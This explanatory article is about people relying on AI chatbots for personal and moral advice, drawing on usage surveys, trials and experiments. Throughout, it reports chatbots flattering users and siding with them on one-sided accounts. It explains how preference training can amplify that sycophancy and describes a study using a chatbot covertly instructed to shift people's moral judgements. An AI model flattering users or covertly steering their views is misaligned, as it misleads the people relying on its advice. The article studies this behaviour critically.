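# Relying on AI advice in moral and personal decisions, and noticing when the adviser agrees too readily

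## What people ask chatbots about their lives

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice on private matters, including quarrels, break-ups, money, children and whether to leave a job. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how this advice changes what people think and do. Much of their work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the case warrants.

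In one invented example, Nora and Tess have been friends since school. Two weeks before Tess's wedding, they quarrel because Tess has told other guests about Nora's debts, and Nora doesn't go to the wedding. A week after the wedding, Nora describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks, "Was I wrong?" She leaves out that Tess rang twice to apologise, and that she herself had promised to give a reading at the ceremony. The chatbot's answer may influence, a little or a lot, whether Nora writes to Tess.

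### How often people ask

The most detailed count is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations qualified, roughly 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The rest covered parenting, law, ethics, spirituality and personal development.

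So relationship questions make up only about 0.7% of the filtered conversations. A strict reading of Anthropic's definition might even exclude Nora's question, because she asks about something she has already done rather than what to do next.

Definitions matter even more in the figures for ChatGPT. OpenAI classed 49% of messages in 2025 as "Asking" and took this as a sign that people value the chatbot most as an adviser, though the category also includes plain requests for information. The same research put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at 1.9% of conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Then in November 2026 an employee gave The New York Times an internal OpenAI document that classed about 15% of conversations as requests for life advice, nearly half of them about conflicts with other people, according to Infobae's *Uno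 de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). Those conflicts alone would make up some 7% of all conversations, more than three times the earlier figure. Part of the difference may be real growth, but OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from a wider definition.

Company logs count conversations, while surveys count people and give a steadier picture, at least for adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five used them this way.

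*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger number, 27% of adult internet users. The Center counted everyone who had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months, including "to amuse or entertain themselves." Of these people, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about one internet user in ten, close to Pew's result. Yet 53% of the same group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with others. Agreeing with a general statement is probably easier than ticking off something one has done in the past six months. One respondent had described a relationship to the chatbot and asked "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?", which is nearly Nora's question.

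Estimates for teenagers vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A year later, the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed more than 5,000 tweens and teens. It found that 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed (Chatterjee, 2026, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*). Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the second question covers far more, including the 15-year-old in Chatterjee's story who kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK.

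Two similar surveys run a year apart provide better evidence of a rise. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had sought a chatbot's advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1%. Most of those who had done so had told nobody about it.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its predictions. At that stage the model only continues text, so if it were given Nora's message, it might well produce another paragraph of her story.

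Further training turns it into something that answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers to the same message and a person marks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. They choose the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

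$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and then they adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher.

Training can magnify a small preference for agreeable replies. Suppose raters see two equally well-written replies to Nora, one telling her she was right to stay away and the other that she owes Tess an apology, and 60% prefer the first. The gap between the replies' scores, $r_A - r_B$, is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. In the standard set-up, developers weigh the score against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting too far from the original model. Training that reached its ideal end point would multiply the odds of the first reply over the second by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the original model produces both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives the agreeable reply 98% of the time. Real training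 never reaches this point, and developers can instruct raters in writing to reward candour, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't describe an actual product.

This process can produce flattery even if nobody involved wants it. A rater who reads Nora's account, which leaves out the phone calls, may sincerely think the reply that sides with her is better.

Some evidence suggests that users also prefer agreeable chatbots. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues had more than 2,400 people talk to agreeable and less agreeable chatbots. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more and were more willing to come back, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. The researchers suspect that developers therefore have little reason to remove a trait that keeps users returning. Fortune (2026) also describes a protest over OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o,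 a model that critics had called too agreeable. The protest is weaker evidence of what people in general prefer, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose that model each day.

Developers can also train models without relying on human ratings. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's relationship conversations, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios in which users push back or give many one-sided details. The model produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic reports less sycophancy in the models that followed, but says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from this training, since many other things changed at the same time. Training can make a model more or less prone to agree, and this tendency may differ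 a good deal between models.

### Why "Was I wrong?" is a hard question to check

Nora can't look up the answer to her question, and no obvious outcome will show her if the advice was wrong. If she had asked which train would get her to the church by noon, she could have checked the answer against a timetable, and a wrong answer would have left her stranded on the platform.

The chatbot has only Nora's side of the story, from her text and her answers to whatever it asks. A friend who knew both women might ask what Tess said afterwards. According to Infobae's summary of the internal OpenAI document, one of ChatGPT's faults is that it starts its analysis before gathering enough context. Anthropic found the same kind of failure in Claude, which sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Other people can supply missing context, and 22% of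 those who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals and digital sources. But in the Elon survey 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else, so nobody else could correct those accounts.

Personal questions also seldom have answers that can be looked up. Some have no knowable answer, such as whether a partner will come to love someone again, yet the OpenAI document mentions firm replies to people who asked this. Others, like Nora's, have better and worse answers. This is a problem for researchers as much as for users, because researchers cannot call an answer too agreeable without some idea of how much agreement the case deserved. Cheng's team borrowed a standard from Reddit, where people post their conflicts and strangers judge them, and took 2,000 prompts from posts in which the consensus went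 against the poster. That consensus doesn't prove the poster was wrong, but it is more convincing than it first sounds. The strangers sided with the other person even though they had read the poster's own version, which presumably put the poster in a good light.

Agreement can also be hard to spot in a chatbot's wording. One of the prompts came from someone who had lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. Without saying the lie was right, a model began by calling the user's behaviour "unconventional" and suggesting that they had sincerely wanted to find out what the relationship was really like.

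Finally, Nora would like to hear that she did nothing wrong, and she would have to check the answer with the same judgement she is asking about. If the chatbot wrongly clears her, nothing will reveal the mistake the way a missed train reveals a wrong departure time. Tess will stay out of her life, which is what Nora would expect if Tess had been at fault.

### How researchers study the effect

Usage figures cannot show how advice affects people. Conversation logs do not record what happens after the user closes the window, and people who often seek advice may differ from others in many ways. Researchers need experiments to measure the effects of advice, and a few technical terms come up in nearly all of them.

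A study might recruit 200 people who, like Nora, each have a real quarrel to discuss. In *random assignment*, a computer picks 100 of them by chance to talk to an agreeable chatbot and puts the other 100 in a *control condition*, a comparison group that might talk to a chatbot that takes no side. Stubborn people and forgiving people should then be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference afterwards suggests that the chatbot caused it. In *preregistration*, the researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. This guards against mistaking chance results for real effects. A team that tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to pass by chance even if the chatbot has no effect.

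After the chat, participants rate a statement such as "I was in the right" on a *seven-point scale*, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Say the agreeable group averages 5.2 and the control group 4.6. Whether 0.6 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary anyway, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. The result is *Cohen's d*:

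$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5, $d$ is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A $d$ of 0.4 means a random member of the agreeable group would rate themselves more in the right than a random member of the control group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved a result. In the imaginary experiment, the 95% interval for $d$ runs from about 0.12 to 0.68. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, but the effect could still be tiny or fairly large. Surveys have the same uncertainty. In the Elon survey of 1,000 people, 53% said they turn to AI about difficult situations with others. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of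 AI Companions*, give a margin of error of 3.68 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 57%. That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the effect of question wording, which moved the figures above by much more.

Nearly every experiment of this kind should be read with caution, because how people answer on a seven-point scale may not match what they actually do, such as whether they phone someone.

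Researchers have used these tools to study three questions about people in Nora's position: how much weight they give to what the chatbot tells them, whether they notice when it agrees with them more than it should, and what happens to their trust and their habit of working things out for themselves as they return with more quarrels.

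## How much weight people give to AI advice

*Reliance* means letting a human or AI adviser's answer change one's judgement, decision or action. Researchers use the word for several things that can occur separately. If the chatbot tells Nora she was partly at fault, she may change her opinion and agree. She may follow a recommendation, such as writing to Tess, while still believing that Tess started it. She may let the chatbot decide for her and do whatever it says, which is a form of oracle use, the habit of asking an AI system for a verdict instead of for help in reaching one's own. Or, if the chatbot agrees with her, she may keep her opinion but become more confident in it.

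Most studies measure only whether advice changes people's opinions or only whether it changes their actions. They can therefore miss its effect on someone like Nora, who might write the letter without changing her mind, or change her mind and do nothing about it.

### Measuring a change of mind

Psychologists usually study shifted opinions with a simple task. A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

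$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose Nora rates how far she was in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. She starts at 5, the chatbot's answer amounts to a 2, and she ends at 4. Her weight of advice is (4 − 5) / (2 − 5), or one third. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean she fully adopted its view.

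If the chatbot also answers 5, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the formula has no value. If Nora stays at 5, as she probably will, the result is 0/0, which could equally describe someone who relied entirely on the chatbot and someone who never read its answer. Near-agreement can produce extreme values. If the chatbot answers 4.9 and Nora moves to 4 for her own reasons, the formula gives a weight of 10. Researchers often change values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0.

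So the standard measure of reliance cannot capture the effect of an adviser's agreement, which is a serious gap for research on sycophancy. It still works if the chatbot agrees with Nora but goes further than she did. If she starts at 5, hears 7 and ends at 6, her weight is one half. When the chatbot simply agrees, its influence is most likely to appear in her confidence. Nora might be 60% sure of her 5 before the chat and 90% sure afterwards, which gives her less reason to ask a mutual friend what Tess said. Researchers can measure this change, but only by asking about confidence separately.

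### How people treat advice from other people

Before chatbots, psychologists had run this task many times with human advisers. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The results did not vary with participants' age, gender or how individualist their culture was.

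People give their own opinion more weight than someone else's, perhaps because they know their own reasons and can only guess at the adviser's. Psychologists call this *egocentric discounting*, and it is central to Yaniv and Kleinberger's account of how people take advice in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000).

Calling it "discounting" assumes that people should move further, and the usual benchmark is 50%. If two people's errors are equally large and independent of each other, the errors partly cancel and the average of the two estimates is the best bet. But as Jaquiery (2021), in *Context of advice*, points out, equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate. If neither side leans systematically too high or too low, the best weight is

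$$w = \frac{s_{\text{own}}^2}{s_{\text{own}}^2 + s_{\text{adviser}}^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of each side's errors. An adviser whose errors are half as large as one's own deserves a weight of 0.8, and an adviser whose errors are twice as large deserves 0.2. A random number generator deserves nothing. On this reckoning the 32% that people give to poor advisers could easily be too much, even though the same people give good advisers too little. *Overreliance* means giving advice more weight than its quality warrants, so nobody can diagnose it from the weight alone.

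The formula also assumes that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent. A chatbot that has heard only Nora's side of the quarrel will tend to repeat her mistakes, and averaging her judgment with the chatbot's doesn't cancel the mistakes they share.

Most of these experiments concerned things like rents and coffee sales, which are very different from personal matters such as a quarrel between friends. However, Bailey and colleagues found that participants who knew nothing about an adviser's quality took more advice on subjective or uncertain estimates than on ones with a definite answer. This is a small reason to expect people to be open to advice on personal questions.

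### Do people distrust machines?

For decades many psychologists believed that people distrust advice from a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence. In its experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or to those of a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

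*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true figure. The half who were told it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, while those told it came from other people gave it 0.30. The pattern held for forecasts of how songs would do in the charts and even for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. Active researchers who were asked to predict the attraction result expected the reverse.

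The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human. Dietvorst's team never claimed that people avoid algorithms in general, though other researchers later cited the paper as if it had. Logg's participants favoured the algorithm over other people, but the preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

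People turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but they rarely see one when they ask a question like Nora's. None of these experiments tested whether people react the same way to chatbots, but if they do, those who ask chatbots for personal advice may rarely get this reason to be wary.

### The UK trial of personal advice

The largest test of what people do with a chatbot's personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly matching the UK population, for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. They then had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o under one of nine randomly assigned conditions.

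In eight of the nine conditions, participants discussed their problem. These conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. In the ninth condition, the control, participants discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported, among other things, whether they had followed the advice.

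Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, a gap of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Giving the model personal details raised the share who said so from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Stressing safety or asking for concrete advice had no clear effect.

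The team also checked whether people were more careful when more was at stake. An automatic grader scored the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time even in the top categories. The severity of the problem mattered somewhat. People followed advice most often on problems of moderate severity, but 62% of those who rated their problem's severity "very high" still reported following it.

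Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, which goes slightly beyond their data. For ethical reasons, the study didn't assign people to serious or trivial problems, and the problems were mostly fairly mild. High-stakes advice may also have been more cautious or better argued, in which case it would be sensible to follow it as often as low-stakes advice.

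GPT-4o graded every reply for five parts of sycophancy: excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement, putting the user's preferences first and seeking the user's approval. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an unplanned analysis of the separate parts, flattery and approval-seeking were associated with a greater tendency to follow the advice. This is only a lead for further research, because testing five parts made a chance finding more likely and people were not randomly assigned to more or less flattering replies. A person who seeks praise may both draw flattery out of the model and be readier to take its advice. The grades may also be unreliable, since GPT-4o was marking its own replies and critics had called it too agreeable.

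People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This fits poorly with the idea that people follow only advice they wanted to hear, although the team did not vary surprise experimentally either.

The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't. But the same was true of those who followed advice about their hobbies, so the explanation may be that people who are ready to change something in their lives both act on advice and feel better.

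### How far to trust the 75.6%

The trial was large and kept nearly all its participants. Its questions were about real life rather than a laboratory task, but its main figure is still easy to misread.

The finding relies on self-reports. Participants may misremember, or may say they followed the advice because they think the researchers want to hear it. Even in the hobby group, where people had only chatted about a pastime, almost 60% said weeks later that they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o gives suggestions even in conversations about hobbies, and trying a new board game takes little effort, so a report of having followed advice doesn't imply an important decision.

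The trial also doesn't show what people would have done without the advice. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, and whose chatbot recommended it, counts as having followed advice. Weight of advice excludes cases where the person already agreed with the adviser, while a yes-or-no question about following advice counts them all as influence. An agreeable adviser's actual influence is somewhere between the two, but neither measure can show where. Comparison with the hobby group doesn't help, because its members received different advice about different things. A group that received the same advice from a friend, or no advice, would have been a more useful comparison.

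The team also added a safety filter that ordinary chatbots lack. A second model checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful. A later review found that only 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one, so the filter can hardly have changed how often people followed advice. Because of the filter, though, the trial provides no evidence on whether people would follow harmful advice. Participants had also read a warning to treat the advice with caution, which if anything makes it more striking that they followed it so often.

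### Moving part of the way

An experiment on pensions avoids several of these problems by recording what people chose before and after the advice. In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. A cash bonus depended on how the chosen portfolio performed in a simulation. Participants then saw a recommendation, which they knew came from an AI system, and could revise their choice.

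The team calculated the weight of advice across eleven numbers at once by measuring how far each person moved along the straight line from their first portfolio to the recommended one. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and they moved about halfway on average, for a weight of 0.51. The average across all participants was 0.41, counting those who changed nothing as zero.

Among those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, or about 77% of all participants. Almost the same share reported following advice in the UK trial, though the tasks are so different that the match is surely a coincidence. A yes-or-no question might have recorded that three quarters of these employees followed the AI, even though on average they moved less than half the way to its recommendation.

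Even the 0.41 may overstate the AI's influence, because some people would have moved in that direction on a second look without any advice. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by having a computer give half the participants a risky recommendation and the other half a cautious one. If everyone had copied the advice, the two groups' final portfolios would have differed by the full gap between the recommendations. If everyone had ignored it, they would have differed only by chance. They differed by 37% of the gap (confidence interval 30% to 43%). This is the cleanest figure available for how much an AI recommendation changes a choice, although it comes from one-off written advice about money rather than a conversation.

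Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving the return they could expect for that risk. This study also found egocentric discounting. In a survey afterwards, 27% of participants thought their first portfolio beat the AI's on both risk and return, and only 3% were right. The overconfident participants moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else, though some of them may have overstated their own portfolio's merits after deciding to keep it.

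All these figures are close to the weight people give human advisers. The figure of 0.41 lies between Bailey's 37% for neutral advisers and 48% for good ones. The comparison is rough because Choi's team did not include a human adviser, but nothing in it suggests that people give up their own judgement to AI when the advice is a table of numbers.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an adviser changes a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers ($d$ = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the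 chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

The chatbot may still have influenced how much people gave. The evidence for "no difference" between the chatbot and no advice was weak, and a true gap of several pounds would fit the data. Some people could also have given more after the chat and others less, which would cancel out in the average.

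Another possible explanation is that the model accommodated participants' views, as Maier and colleagues think it did. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions, and it affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for humans. An adviser that moves towards a person's view gives them little reason to change it. Donations can't show whether people became more confident in a choice they had already made. The researchers also asked participants for their preference before the chat, and it strongly predicted the final donation.

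People may also adopt an adviser's language. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it in their own words. Their advice was closer in vocabulary and meaning to their chatbot's messages than to comparable messages they had not seen. If Nora writes to Tess, some of her phrases may be the chatbot's, even if her opinion of the quarrel hasn't changed.

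### Is heavy reliance a mistake?

Whether a weight of 0.41, or a following rate of 75.6%, is too high depends on how good the advice is. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that AI advice can be good. The researchers took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personnel managers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rated and ranked the four answers without knowing their sources.

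These experts ranked both models above the top-voted human reply, and the gap widened when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. They often guessed correctly which answers came from an AI but still preferred them. GPT-4o, the model in the UK trial, did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly everything except sycophancy. If the realistic alternative is a stranger on the internet, giving more weight to a chatbot's advice looks reasonable.

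But the experts judged how good the advice seemed, and nobody checked whether it worked. The models' answers may also have been rated higher because they were longer and tidier. For questions like Nora's, the choice of forum matters most. People who post there already accept that they need to change, and their problem is usually with themselves, so there is usually no second person like Tess whose side is missing. An expert who read only Nora's account of the quarrel would lack Tess's side, just as the chatbot did, and might well give high marks to a warm, clear answer that wrongly told Nora she was not at fault.

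Advice that reads well can also fail when people use it. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots were less helpful than search engines for medical decisions and gave inaccurate and inconsistent information. They describe their study, reported in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, as the largest of how the public uses chatbots for such decisions. People in the UK trial were most likely to follow advice about health, at 73%, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers.

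In a July 2026 poll for the price-comparison site Uswitch, 23% of 837 UK adults who had turned to AI for advice said that wrong advice had caused them a real problem (*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice*, 2026). About a fifth of those, or roughly 5% of all the advice-seekers, said it had damaged a relationship. The poll could not count people who never found out that the advice was wrong.

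## Moral advice from a machine

Nora is asking for a moral judgement. In experiments, people's moral judgements move quite easily when a chatbot gives them a verdict, even though people might be expected to guard these more closely than their pension choices. Someone could let an AI system pick her investments and still think it has no business telling her whether she wronged a friend.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

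The best-known experiment used the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

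For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, though the questions differed only in wording. The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 US residents. Each participant read one version of the dilemma and one of the answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

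The advice shifted judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. It had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot.

These results cover only 767 of the participants, the 41% who could afterwards name both their adviser and its recommendation. The team had preregistered this exclusion rule, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it was across everyone recruited, because the advice is unlikely to have swayed many people who couldn't say what it was.

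The experiment also tested whether people know that advice has influenced them. When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. No individual answer can be checked, and many of these people may have been right. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the judgements that the two groups said they would have made without it should have matched. Instead, they differed almost as much as the groups' actual judgements. Some participants had either mistaken the chatbot's view for their own or didn't want to admit that it had swayed them. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

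Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan and added a group who received no advice. Of these 111 people, about half approved of throwing the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four problems, including the two trolley dilemmas. The advice changed answers about the switch but had no detectable effect on answers about pushing the stranger, perhaps because the thought of pushing someone to their death arouses strong feelings.

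Ikeda's study did not reproduce the most dramatic result from 2023, in which advice reversed the majority's judgment in the bridge dilemma. This may be because Ikeda apparently kept participants who hadn't absorbed the advice. The comparison with the no-advice group is also imperfect, because that group answered in an earlier, separate survey. People who generally find decisions hard were more open to influence, while trust in AI made no difference.

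### Everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used problems much closer to Nora's than the trolley dilemma, which few people ever face. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the money. The team showed advice of this kind on six dilemmas to 189 British adults, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. The direction of the advice shifted answers by about 13 points on a 100-point slider, and the supposed source made no clear difference. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. People in those studies often revised everyday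 decisions when the advice opposed their first choice.

A small experiment in Hong Kong suggests that such changes can last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and reached 4.7 after two weeks, though only 26 people contributed to those figures.

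One weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people answer a second time, even without any argument, and here that drift would look like persuasion. The average rating in the neutral condition stayed flat, but it combined people who started high with people who started low, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A larger study that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing.

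They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their only evidence is that participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. A person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it, so the ratings are weak evidence about awareness. The comparison of no-advice judgements in the trolley experiment is much better evidence that people misjudge an adviser's influence.

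### Do the reasons matter?

*Moral deference* means accepting a moral claim because an adviser has made it, without relying on one's own grasp of the reasons. Nora defers if she changes her mind just because the chatbot gave a verdict, but she learns something if she changes it because the chatbot pointed out something she had overlooked.

Landes and colleagues tried to tell the two apart. In their second study, 490 people gave a first answer to a dilemma and then put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to be useless for half of them. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower. Everyone then received sensible advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot.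 The selfish and unselfish recommendations moved answers apart by about 24 points among people who had seen good advice earlier and about 29 points among those who had seen the nonsense, a difference that could easily be chance.

People evidently weren't deferring to AdviceAI because of its track record, but its arguments might have persuaded them, so the third study varied those. All 663 participants were advised to take the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it, another read only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Good reasons worked no better than no reasons, and absurd ones pushed people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, adopt the verdict.

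Krügel and his co-authors reached a similar result in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted a bare recommendation on a trolley-type dilemma as readily as one with an argument attached, whether they believed the advice came from a machine or a human moral adviser.

This is decent but inconclusive evidence of deference. In the laptop dilemma, the "no reasons" version recommended the choice "where you sell the laptop for more money" and then mentioned the $300 offer again, so it already contained the main reason for selling online. A reader who found it persuasive might have been weighing the extra $100 for herself, and three more sentences about future tech upgrades may have added nothing. A fairer test would use a dilemma in which people don't think of the decisive reason on their own. Nora's quarrel may well be like that. She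 knows she was hurt, but she may not have thought about what it was like for Tess to have a gap in the ceremony where the reading should have been.

### Good answers from a source people distrust

People often rate AI moral reasoning highly if they don't know where it came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 US adults read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the answer that raters judged best among those of 68 philosophy undergraduates. Without knowing that AI was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more. They saw no difference in compassion.

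Participants had a moderate preference for GPT-4. Their median score for overall quality was −1.4, on a scale from −10 (chose GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (chose the student in every pair). The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, which leave little to argue about, so participants were mostly comparing explanations, and explaining a clear case takes a different skill from deciding whether Nora was wrong.

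In a harder test, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to Landes and colleagues, people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Writing style may account for some of the difference. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in writing would not determine which advice people found more useful. Even when the styles match, such ratings measure only which advice readers prefer.

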